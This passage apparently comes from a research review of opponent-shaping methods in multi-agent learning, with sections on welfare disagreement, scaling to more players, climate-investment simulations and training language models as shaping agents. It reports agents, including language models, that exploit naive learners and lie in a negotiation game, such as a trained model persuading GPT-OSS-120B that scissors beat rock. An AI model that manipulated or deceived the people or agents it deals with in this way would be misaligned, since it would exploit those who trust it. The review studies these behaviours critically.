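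Lee and colleagues did not treat the other methods entirely equally. SHAPER narrowly missed its pass mark in the IPD, but they included it with a warning. COALA-PG, for which no code is available, passed a check on steering naive learners but failed one on training in a mixed group, the setup that had originally produced cooperation. They therefore entered a version trained only against naive learners. It came last in the IPD, but this is little evidence of how a version successfully trained in a mixed group would perform.

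### When agents cooperate in different ways

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate, resist exploitation and still fail together. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games with several cooperative outcomes that favour different players. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one:

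| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is not a social dilemma, because neither player can gain by breaking an agreement. But the players have two reasonable agreements to choose from. Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss that both players can see would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another standard criterion in bargaining theory. If two designers train their agents on different criteria, the agents may choose different concerts and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

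One study tested LOLA and a version of amTFT whose cooperative policy can maximise any chosen measure of welfare. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from different training runs usually cooperated with each other. In the repeated concert game, LOLA agents always coordinated with their training partners. But some pairs had settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate.

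The researchers also built a Coin Game with this kind of conflict. Both players must step onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. Each "disagreement coin" belongs to one player, who can take it alone. Collecting only cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but it is fairer if the player who benefits less also takes some disagreement coins.

On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result by either standard, amTFT pairs scored 0.82 when both maximised total reward and 0.95 when both also cared about equality. They scored 0.12 when the first player maximised total reward and the second cared about equality, but 0.92 with the roles reversed. The roles probably matter because a clash occurs only if the player who benefits less claims extra coins and the other regards this as defection. The amTFT agents did punish some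 actions meant to make the outcome fairer.

To remedy this, Stastny and colleagues give an agent a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. If its partner seems to be following another measure in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. This raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first player was flexible in this way, whether or not the second was, and to 0.69 when only the second was. The method cannot help when the two agents' sets do not overlap.

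Flexibility has a price, because a stubborn partner gets its preferred outcome. Suppose that designers choose between a stubborn agent and a flexible one for the concert game, and that two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time. Ignoring the time they need to agree, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
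| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each designer does better with a stubborn agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other is stubborn, so the designers are playing Chicken. Stastny and colleagues argue that no choice of policy removes this trade-off between working with many partners and resisting exploitation.

Their remedy also requires each agent to know the other's rewards and a designer to list the acceptable measures in advance. The LOLA results in the two Coin Games may be less reliable, because they came from a lightly modified version of the original program, in which Zhao and colleagues later reported bugs. The concert game used exact gradients and does not depend on that code.

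### Is shaping cooperation or manipulation?

Duque and colleagues present opponent shaping as a way to find equilibria that benefit everyone, but a shaping agent maximises its own return, and the result depends on its partner. DUOS is an especially clear example because the same learned rule cooperates with a copy of itself and exploits a naive learner.

When DUOS began a series of IPD matches against a naive learner, both players cooperated about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To find out how this happened, Lee and colleagues had the same naive learners play against DUOS's final policy, held fixed from the first match. The learners ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore obtained their cooperation by changing its policy as they learned.

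The naive learner's average over the whole series was 0.90, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting and less than the 1.15 it earned against the fixed policy. So DUOS's influence made it worse off. Other methods treated naive learners quite differently:

| Method | Its own reward per round | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
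| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |

LOLA also steers its partner for its own benefit, but the naive learner it played against still earned most of what it would have under full cooperation, so anticipating a partner's learning is not harmful in itself. But the naive learner's reward alone is not enough to judge by, because even extortion can leave a partner better off than mutual defection would. Researchers who call a method cooperative should report what its partners earn, how the gain is divided, and what the partners would have earned without the influence. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports similar exploitation by language models, including in matching pennies, where no outcome can benefit both players.

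One defence of these methods, as in Weis and colleagues' account of mutual extortion, is that equally capable agents cooperate because they can exploit each other. On this view, a designer cannot simply remove the ability to exploit. But that ability protects only partners that can resist, so a slower or simpler learner can still be exploited.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest another route to cooperation. They trained a separate version of DUOS only in self-play, without naive learners or exploiters, and its copies reached full cooperation in the IPD within about ten matches. These agents never had to learn exploitation, but they shared credit for their average return, and a designer can arrange that only when training both agents. This version did not enter the tournament, so it is still unknown how it would treat a naive learner or fare against an agent that exploits such learners.

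## Moving to more players and larger worlds

Most of the opponent-aware agents described so far played against one other agent in a small game. A larger game may have more players, need larger policies, be only partly observable or last longer, and each of these makes opponent shaping harder for a different reason.

### Influence spread over a group

In a public goods game, each contribution gives the same amount to every player, including the contributor. Suppose there are five players, and a contribution of 1 gives each of them 0.6. The group receives 3 in total, but a player who contributes alone loses 0.4.

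Now suppose one of the other players reciprocates by matching the average contribution of the other four. If the first player contributes 1, this average rises by 0.25, so the reciprocator contributes 0.25 more in the next round. That returns only 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the first player, who lost 0.4 by contributing. The first player therefore needs at least three such reciprocators, who together return 0.45, to gain from contributing. In a two-player game where each player receives 0.75 for every 1 contributed, a lone contributor loses 0.25 and a partner who matches the contribution returns 0.75. One reciprocator is enough there, even though the pair receives only 1.5 for every 1 contributed.

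These figures ignore discounting and all rounds after the next one. Later rounds help a little, because reciprocators also respond to each other. If the first player contributes in every round and two others keep matching the average, each of the two ends up contributing a third of the full amount, and together they return exactly 0.4 per round. The first player would then break even without discounting, but would lose with any discounting at all.

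Dilution also limits what a shaping agent can teach. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) uses an N-player prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises each other player's by 2. Suppose one agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round, and the rest are naive learners who do not reciprocate. A learner that cooperates raises this share by 1/(N - 1), so it gets back 2/(N - 1) on average. With two players, it gets back 2, twice what it gave up. With three, it gets back only the 1 it gave up, and with five, it gets back 0.5.

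The agent could instead copy one learner and ignore the rest, but then only that learner has a reason to cooperate. Or it could cooperate only when everyone else did, but then a learner's choice makes no difference unless all the others cooperate.

### Tests with three to five players

Souly and colleagues tested LOLA and SHAPER in four repeated games with three, four and five players. One shaping agent played with naive learners, which used recurrent networks and PPO. SHAPER increased the group's total reward more than LOLA did in most of the games. But the advantage of both methods over a group of naive learners shrank as the number of players grew.

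The games differ in how many players have to cooperate. In Snowdrift, one player can clear the road for everyone. In the Tragedy of the Commons, cooperating reduces a player's payoff by 3, and everyone receives 5 if enough players cooperate. SHAPER exploited its partners in every three-player game. With more players, it had the most trouble in the Tragedy of the Commons and Stag Hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile only if a majority takes part.

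Cooperation isn't always harder to learn in a larger group. The Tragedy of the Commons requires three cooperators whether it has four or five players. If everyone chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time in the group of four and 50% of the time in the group of five. Agents that have just started learning are therefore more likely to discover the benefit of cooperating in the larger group.

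Adding more shaping agents helped only in some games. In Snowdrift, it raised the total reward because the SHAPERs could more easily get a naive learner to clear the road. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. When they were the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the total fell. In the Tragedy of the Commons and Stag Hunt, two SHAPERs in a group of three learned to divide the roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but SHAPERs in larger groups did not coordinate. The SHAPERs in each group had trained together from the start, so a lack of shared training does not explain this failure. Their networks had only 16 hidden units, and larger ones might do better.

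The number of players also matters when no agent tries to shape the others. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), all five training runs in Commons Harvest kept good outcomes with two to four players, but performance collapsed with five to seven. In another game, where picking mushrooms makes more of them grow, total reward rose with the number of players. Researchers who compare group sizes therefore need to test ordinary learners at every size, or they may mistake an effect of group size for an effect of the shaping method. The Harvest game in which Advantage Alignment outscored PPO had seven players, which is in the range where performance collapsed in the 2025 study.

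### The cost of computing influence

LOLA has a second-order term for every opponent, so a game in which all N players use it requires N(N - 1) of these terms per update, which is 2 for two players, 20 for five and 42 for seven. If every policy had 21,896 parameters, the size of SHAPER's largest network, the matrix of second derivatives in each term would have about 479 million entries. Its size is not the main obstacle, because software can multiply such a matrix by a vector without storing it.

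Sampling noise is harder to avoid. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* attributes unstable learning in the early methods to the high variance of higher-order derivatives. A rough calculation shows how extra players add to this variance. Suppose that each of N agents responds to the average action of the others, so its influence on each of them is proportional to 1/(N - 1). Suppose also that the errors in an agent's N - 1 estimated terms, one per opponent, are independent and equally large. The terms then add up to the same signal as with one opponent, but the variance of their sum is N - 1 times as high, so an equally accurate update would need about four times as many sampled games with five players as with two. The true factor may be higher or lower, because the agent estimates all the terms from the same games.

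Looking further ahead makes the derivatives even less reliable. Lee and colleagues avoided differentiating through learning steps when they trained DUOS, because small changes can grow from one step to the next until the gradients explode. This problem gets worse when the steps include the opponent's learning.

M-FOS and SHAPER do not need these derivatives, but they need very long training. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* gives an upper bound on the samples needed by a version of M-FOS that uses tables instead of neural networks and trains against naive learners. The number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy, apart from a constant error, grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and players in the game.

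The growth is exponential because the method divides the space of all possible policies into a grid. In a two-player game with two actions and one round of memory, each player faces five situations and stores a value for each action in each situation, which makes a table of 10 values. With ten grid points per value, the two tables have 10^20 possible combinations. Three players face nine situations and store 18 values each, which gives 10^54 combinations. Neural networks can generalise between similar policies, so M-FOS may need far fewer samples than this bound. The tabular version did need exponentially more samples in matching pennies as the researchers enlarged the game.

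The training times in published experiments also differ greatly:

- Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER in a small grid world for about five days on eight graphics processors, or 960 processor-hours. The program tested 1,000 variants of the network in each of 1,000 rounds of selection, and each variant played 500 episodes of 128 steps. That is at least 64 billion steps.
- Best Response Shaping took about 48 processor-hours per run in Coin Game, according to Duque and colleagues.
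- Duque and colleagues' own runs of Advantage Alignment, in a simulation with eight agents, took about four hours on one processor.

The games and processors were not the same, but a difference this large affects which methods researchers can try. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* cites computational scalability as one reason for choosing Advantage Alignment.

### SHAPER's two kinds of memory

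Khan and colleagues designed SHAPER after asking what a shaping agent has to remember, and they distinguish history from context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to reward or punish its partner's last moves. Context is what happened in earlier episodes with the same partner, which shows how the partner's policy is changing as it learns.

M-FOS splits the two kinds of memory between its two networks, which have to learn to work together. SHAPER's single recurrent network keeps its memory when an episode ends and erases it only when a new partner arrives. The Good Shepherd has neither kind and sees the previous round only when the game provides it.

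Two tests show the benefit of context. In the first, a naive learner in the IPD stopped learning after two episodes, which had not happened in training. SHAPER responded by exploiting the learner's fixed policy, or by defecting if the learner defected. It averaged -0.8 per round, compared with -1.25 for a version without context. The second test used matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds. SHAPER won 0.5 per round, while a version whose memory was erased after every episode won nothing. With 100-round episodes, both versions won 0.5 per round, because a single episode was long enough for an agent to work out its opponent's current policy.

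Khan and colleagues then moved to "IPD in the Matrix", their 8×8 version of Melting Pot's spatial prisoner's dilemma, in which agents collect cooperate and defect coins. Each agent sees only part of the grid and cannot see what its partner holds. When one hits the other with a beam, the game pays them both, freezes them for five steps, shows each of them the other's coins and starts again with a fresh set. The average rewards per episode were:

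| Agent | Its own reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Naive learner, trained beforehand | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| Naive learner, trained at the same time | 5.56 | 5.56 |

SHAPER earned the most for itself and for the pair. For M-FOS, the paper reports a mean of 15.49, a standard deviation of 1.28 and a median of 10.47. These figures are inconsistent, because a median cannot be more than one standard deviation from the mean. SHAPER leads M-FOS on either measure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

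SHAPER influenced what its partner learned by controlling which coins were left for it, a method with no equivalent in the ordinary IPD. During the first 20 or so episodes with a new learner, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner could find only cooperate coins, earned some reward from them and came to prefer them. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of SHAPER's were cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. This method depends on a small grid where one agent can reach the coins first, so it would be harder on a larger map or with several learners.

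The equal rewards also depend on the game. In a 100-round IPD, SHAPER averaged -0.1 per round while its naive partner averaged -2.8, close to the partner's worst possible result and well below the -2 it could have secured by defecting.

SHAPER's results in the grid world were less consistent when it played other shaping agents, with all agents' parameters fixed. Two SHAPERs earned 16.48 each, about the same as two M-FOS agents. SHAPER earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, which earned 20.23. But when SHAPER played M-FOS, they earned only 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, little more than two naive learners. Khan and colleagues chose the 8×8 grid because it was the largest that was feasible for them, whereas the Melting Pot map measures 23×15. SHAPER's network for this game had only 21,896 parameters, so the experiment does not show that the method works with large policies.

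### Hidden actions and late replies

In "IPD in the Matrix", an agent cannot see its partner's coins until the two interact. In Harvest and Cleanup, an agent with a limited view may never find out who took an apple or who cleaned the river. If there are only two players, it can still infer that the other player took any apple it didn't take itself, but with five players, any of the other four could have taken it.

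Players have even less influence when others miss some of their actions. In the five-player public goods game, suppose each reciprocator notices a contribution only half the time. The return in the next round falls from 0.15 to 0.075 per reciprocator, so even four of them return only 0.3, less than the 0.4 that contributing costs. If a perfectly patient player also counts all later rounds, four reciprocators return 0.48, which is barely enough.

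An agent that cannot identify who overharvests can still protect the apples by driving others away. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier research on a partially observed version of Harvest in which agents could temporarily remove one another with a beam. The agents first explored, then stripped the trees, and finally learned to remove one another so that fewer were left to harvest. This preserved the apples without any agent learning restraint. A high collective return in Harvest is therefore poor evidence of reciprocity unless researchers also report how often agents remove each other.

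Agents that see only their own rewards may also fail to notice how much those rewards depend on others' work. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models played a version of Cleanup over successive trials and kept notes. At first they cleaned the river together, but more and more of them left the work to others. Their notes suggest that some saw others cleaning and concluded that they could concentrate on harvesting. These agents were not trained to shape one another, so the result shows only that experience alone did not sustain cooperation.

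Longer games add the problem of delay. The earlier condition for cooperating with a partner of reciprocity r in the IPD, 2γr > 1, assumes a reply in the next round. If the reply comes k steps later, the condition becomes

2γ^k r > 1.

With γ = 0.96 and a perfect reciprocator, k can be at most 16 steps. Increasing γ to 0.99 raises the limit to 68. A game of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, however, and even with γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

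Training by evolution avoids part of this difficulty because it scores a network on its total reward over all episodes rather than tracing rewards to individual actions. This may explain why M-FOS did much better in the grid world with evolution than with PPO.

Social rewards can shorten the delay, as they did in the five-player games of Hughes and colleagues. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tested a combined reward for altruism and fairness in Harvest. Agents with this reward learned slowly but harvested at an almost constant rate throughout the game. Agents trained with two other methods learned faster at first, but by the end of training they used up nearly all the apples before the game ended.

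### Companies and investors under climate risk

The largest economic test of opponent shaping so far is Duque and colleagues' 2026 study of investment. They used InvestESG, a simulation of 100 years in which five companies and three investors make decisions every year. Each company decides what share of its capital to spend on mitigation, which lowers climate risk for everyone. Each investor chooses which companies to fund. In year t, the probability of each type of harmful event (extreme heat, heavy rain or drought) is

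μt / (1 + λU) + P₀,

where U is everything that the companies have spent on mitigation so far, λ is how effective this spending is, P₀ is the starting risk and μ sets how fast the risk grows. Every event reduces the companies' capital.

The researchers first found that the standard simulation, with random events, was not a social dilemma in practice. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social scores did not noticeably change the outcome. Companies that cooperated as the simulation's inventors had defined it, by spending 0.5% of their capital on mitigation, ended with a total wealth of about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for selfish PPO agents.

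Duque and colleagues then proved, for a simplified version with fixed investments, that the effectiveness λ determines whether there is a dilemma. If λ is very low, mitigation is a waste for everyone. If it is high enough, mitigation is profitable for an individual company. At some values in between, mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it. In the full simulation, they tried several values and chose 70 times the original λ, where agents with different incentives differed most clearly. The original value came from an estimate of what it would cost to limit warming to 1.5°C, so results at 70 times that value are not forecasts of climate policy.

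At this setting, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO groups, including those whose investors were rewarded for funding responsible companies. Wealth was also spread more evenly among the companies. In a second test, the researchers varied the number of agents but kept the starting capital the same, with ten runs per size. PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards failed to find the best policy with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still found it with up to 10 agents. Duque and colleagues suggest that summing the rewards makes it harder to work out what each agent's actions contributed.

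The selfish PPO agents spent more on mitigation than the Advantage Alignment agents, which invested only when climate risk peaked and shared the cost. This is surprising for a social dilemma, where selfish agents should spend too little on the common good. Both groups reached about the lowest climate risk possible, so the improvement may have come mostly from better timing and coordination, with little free-riding to overcome.

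The comparison between Advantage Alignment and PPO does not isolate the effect of opponent shaping, because the methods also differed in whether agents shared networks. All the companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one network, and all the investors shared another, which makes it difficult for one company to learn to free-ride while the others pay. The PPO agents did not share networks because sharing made them perform worse, so the comparison is between the best version of each method.

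The second feature is a bias that Duque and colleagues identified themselves. Advantage Alignment multiplies the other agents' advantages by the agent's own past advantages, which should average zero. But early in training, the network that predicts returns lags behind the improving policy, so the agent's own advantages tend to be positive. The agent then favours actions that benefit others, whatever those others have done. If the bias is large enough, the rule becomes equivalent to training on summed rewards. The bias fades as the predictions catch up, so some of the cooperation may come from temporary altruism instead of reciprocity. A useful control would be to train PPO agents on their own rewards plus a small share of the others' rewards that shrinks during training.

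### The largest settings tested

The table lists the largest settings for the main methods, excluding language models. A method has more than one row if it did best on different axes in different settings. "Players" counts everyone in the game, including copies of the same agent.

| Method | Largest setting | Players | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Repeated matrix games | 5 | Naive learners |
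| POLA | 3×3 Coin Game (failed on larger boards) | 2 | POLA agents |
| LOQA | 7×7 Coin Game (two of three runs) | 2 | Copies and earlier versions |
| Best Response Shaping | 3×3 Coin Game | 2 | Simulated best replies, copies |
| Reciprocator | Coin Game | 2 | Naive learners, Reciprocators |
| M-FOS | 8×8 "IPD in the Matrix" | 2 | Naive learners |
| SHAPER | 8×8 "IPD in the Matrix" | 2 | Naive learners |
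| SHAPER | Repeated matrix games | 5 | Naive learners, SHAPERs trained in the same group |
| COALA-PG | CleanUp-lite | 2 | Naive learners, COALA-PG agents |
| In-context learning (Weis and colleagues) | 100-round IPD | 2 | Random fixed policies, other learning agents |
| DUOS | Coin Game (no shaping learned) | 2 | Naive learners, other shaping methods |
| Advantage Alignment | Commons Harvest, from images | 7 | Copies, two greedy agents that do not learn |
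| Advantage Alignment | InvestESG | 8 (up to 10 in the scaling test) | Agents trained in the same run, with shared networks |

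## Applying opponent-aware training to language models

SHAPER's largest network had about 22,000 parameters. Two groups have since applied opponent-aware training to language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, using methods derived from SHAPER and Advantage Alignment.

### How language models differ from earlier agents

Most of the agents described so far started from random policies. A language model has already learned from human text, and usually from training to follow instructions, so it may tend to cooperate from its first game. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language models in four social dilemmas, cites evidence that earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

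This willingness depends partly on wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models cooperated steadily when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but mixed the two erratically when the researchers renamed them Circle and Square.

Cooperation may also fade in long games. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the original versions of seven open models with versions trained further on demonstrations and then on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. Showing the players the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the fully trained versions, but by only about 1 point in the originals. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma where players saw the last 40 rounds, the fully trained versions cooperated about 10% of the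 time and the originals about 54%. However, the originals cooperated about equally often at every payoff tested, so their 54% may reflect nearly random choices.

Language models can also adapt within a conversation, because the record of earlier rounds is part of their input. Weis and colleagues used this kind of in-context learning to get small networks to cooperate. A partner can therefore influence a language model through both its current input and the data it is later trained on.

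Language models are too large for second-order methods such as LOLA to be practical. SHAPER avoids second derivatives, but it depends on a recurrent network's memory, and most language models are transformers, which do not have this memory.

### ShapeLLM: putting the memory in the prompt

Segura, Hailes and Musolesi introduced ShapeLLM in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Its prompt contains the rules, both players' last moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred since the start of the trial. The last moves and the counts replace the history and context that SHAPER keeps in its network. The opponent is a naive learner whose prompt contains only the rules and the last moves.

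Both players are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024. They answer with a single token, such as C or D, and any other answer brings a penalty. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The opponent updates its adapter with PPO after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes.

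After training, the pairs played 100 games of 20 rounds. Their average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this IPD, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. The two averages imply that the opponent cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The opponent could have secured 1 per round by always defecting, so this outcome is more severe than extortion. It may have happened because the opponent had almost stopped trying defection and so had little chance to learn that defection scored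 higher.

In matching pennies, the opponent could have averaged 0 by choosing at random, but it became almost perfectly predictable. The researchers had set the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its value in the other games, because at the usual rate pairs of naive learners settled into fixed patterns. The lower rate may have made the opponent easier to exploit and so contributed to the shaper's score.

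In Chicken, every pair of naive learners ended with one player swerving and the other driving straight, but either player could be the one to swerve. The shaper nearly always drove straight while its opponent swerved, which was the best outcome for the shaper. Its opponent could not gain by refusing to swerve, because each player lost 5 in a crash.

The last two games show that the same training can benefit both players. In Stag Hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, while pairs with a shaper consistently reached the better one. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then does best by cooperating with a cooperator (a reward of 6 instead of 4) and defecting against a defector (1 instead of 0). It therefore has a reason to reciprocate, which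 gives its selfish opponent a reason to cooperate.

The researchers also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper then earns more by cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it has no reason to punish defection. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. An agent that cares about total welfare can therefore be worse at teaching its opponent to cooperate than one that prefers mutual cooperation.

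ShapeLLM succeeded in the IPD whether its opponent initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The researchers set these rates by choosing different pairs of letters for the actions, and the shaper's final reward was always at least 3.95. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered its reward to 3.50. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games, opponents and prompts, so these tests do not show that one configuration works for all of them.

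A more serious limitation is that the final scores come from pairs that trained together. The opponent appears to have kept its learned weights from one trial to the next, whereas M-FOS starts each run with a fresh learner. The results are good evidence that a language model can steer its training partner, but they do not show that the trained shaper could steer a new partner.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the models greedy

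In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues first tested training without opponent shaping. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each to maximise its own reward against a copy of itself. They labelled the IPD's actions A and B and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma, so that the models could not rely on descriptions of it in their training data.

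In the IPD, every model started with an average reward above that of mutual defection and fell to that level during training. The agents also ended up uncooperative in two negotiation games, where they learned to claim everything for themselves. The evidence that training removed existing cooperation is weaker in these games, because the Llama and Gemma models did badly from the start. Only the Qwen models did better for a while before becoming greedy too.

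Designers may still want to train negotiators this way. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters earned more than twice as much in two-party bargaining as far larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. If each company trains its own negotiator for such gains, these negotiators may form the greedy pairs that Piche and colleagues observed.

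### Trust-and-Split

One of the negotiation games, Trust-and-Split, requires the agents to talk. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1.
2. Each player sends one message, in which it can reveal its hand, lie about it or try to bargain.
3. Both players say at the same moment how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.
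4. The game reveals both hands and both claims, and the next round begins.

The best joint strategy is to be honest and give all ten coins to the player who values them more. Each player then gets 100 in half the rounds and nothing in the other half. If both always claim ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 or 5 depending on the hand. With honest messages, an agent's average payoffs are:

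| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 50 | 25 |
| **Agent defects** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2.5 and raises the other's by 25, a cost-to-benefit ratio of one to ten, compared with one to two in the standard IPD. By the earlier rule, cooperation is worthwhile when the partner's reciprocity exceeds this ratio, so even weak reciprocity is enough. Using language makes the game harder than the IPD, but its incentives make cooperation much easier. However, lying can increase the temptation to defect. In the experiments, trained cooperators averaged 17.5 against defectors, well below the 25 in the table.

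### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from September 2024, with the same modified advantage that Duque and colleagues used for small networks. Every token an agent writes in a round gets the same credit.

The main difficulty was estimating the advantages. With small agents, researchers usually train an extra network to predict returns, but this has often been unreliable for language models. For tasks with a single reply, they can instead sample several replies to one prompt and compare the rewards. In a game, every reply leads to a different conversation, so sampling several replies at every step would soon require too many continuations.

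The researchers' solution, the group-relative baseline, compares whole games. They play K games with the same random seed, so that the players get the same sequence of hands in each. If Gₖ(t) is a player's discounted return from round t to the end of game k, its estimated advantage is

Aₖ(t) = Gₖ(t) - (1/(K - 1)) Σ_{m≠k} Gₘ(t).

For example, if the returns in four games are 20, 24, 28 and 32, the advantage in the last game is 32 minus the average of the other three, 24, which gives 8. This comparison removes the effect of lucky hands without a prediction network. But by round t the conversations have diverged, so the difference also reflects what happened in earlier rounds. This only adds noise in ordinary policy-gradient learning, but Advantage Alignment multiplies the two players' advantages, so these errors could also change the average direction of the update.

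The agents played half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. Removing this feature made agents greedy in the other negotiation game, in which they split hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Removing the group-relative baseline lowered the average reward in Trust-and-Split from 41 to 27. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in all three games.

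### Cooperation and resistance to exploitation

In the IPD, where mutual cooperation gave a reward of 3 and mutual defection a reward of 1, the trained agents averaged 2.96 with each other over three runs. Against an agent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average rewards per round in the negotiation games, with the first-named agent's reward first. Rewards for pairings with Advantage Alignment agents are averaged over eight runs.

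| Pairing | Splitting items, no messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

Defectors gained little from the Advantage Alignment agents, but those agents exploited unconditional cooperators. The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at about 27.5, the defectors' level, so the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. In the failed runs, the models' language deteriorated and the models often stopped following the required format.

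Telling a model to reciprocate takes much less compute than training it to. When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it largely did so in the IPD but did not cooperate reliably in the negotiation games. The training is therefore most useful where the agent has to work out what cooperation means.

The researchers next used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents to exploit a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the learner started to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Against the fixed Advantage Alignment agents, learners found no profitable way to cheat and learned to cooperate.

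This is stronger evidence of robustness than the scores against fixed defectors, because the learners could search for weaknesses. It doesn't show that Advantage Alignment makes a 7-billion-parameter model generally harder to deceive than a much larger one. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this game, while both OpenAI models, released in 2025, played it without special training and with low reasoning effort.

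### Larger policies, small games

ShapeLLM and the Advantage Alignment experiments show that opponent-aware training can work with policies at least about 100,000 times the size of SHAPER's, although it trains only their adapters. They extend the other dimensions of scale much less. Every game has two players. ShapeLLM's trials last 100 rounds in total, and the games used for Advantage Alignment last ten. Trust-and-Split adds private information, but the players learn each other's hands and claims before the next round, so a defector cannot stay hidden as it can in Cleanup or Harvest.

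It is also unclear whether the training works on other models. When Piche and colleagues applied their Trust-and-Split settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for the new model, so better tuning might fix this. Segura and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 2B.

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, applied language models to longer games, including Cleanup and Commons Harvest. Seven untrained copies of the July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B played Cleanup for 150 steps. They fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of their moves but never turned to face the waste. Training on these single moves raised the share of moves spent firing the beam to 98.4%.

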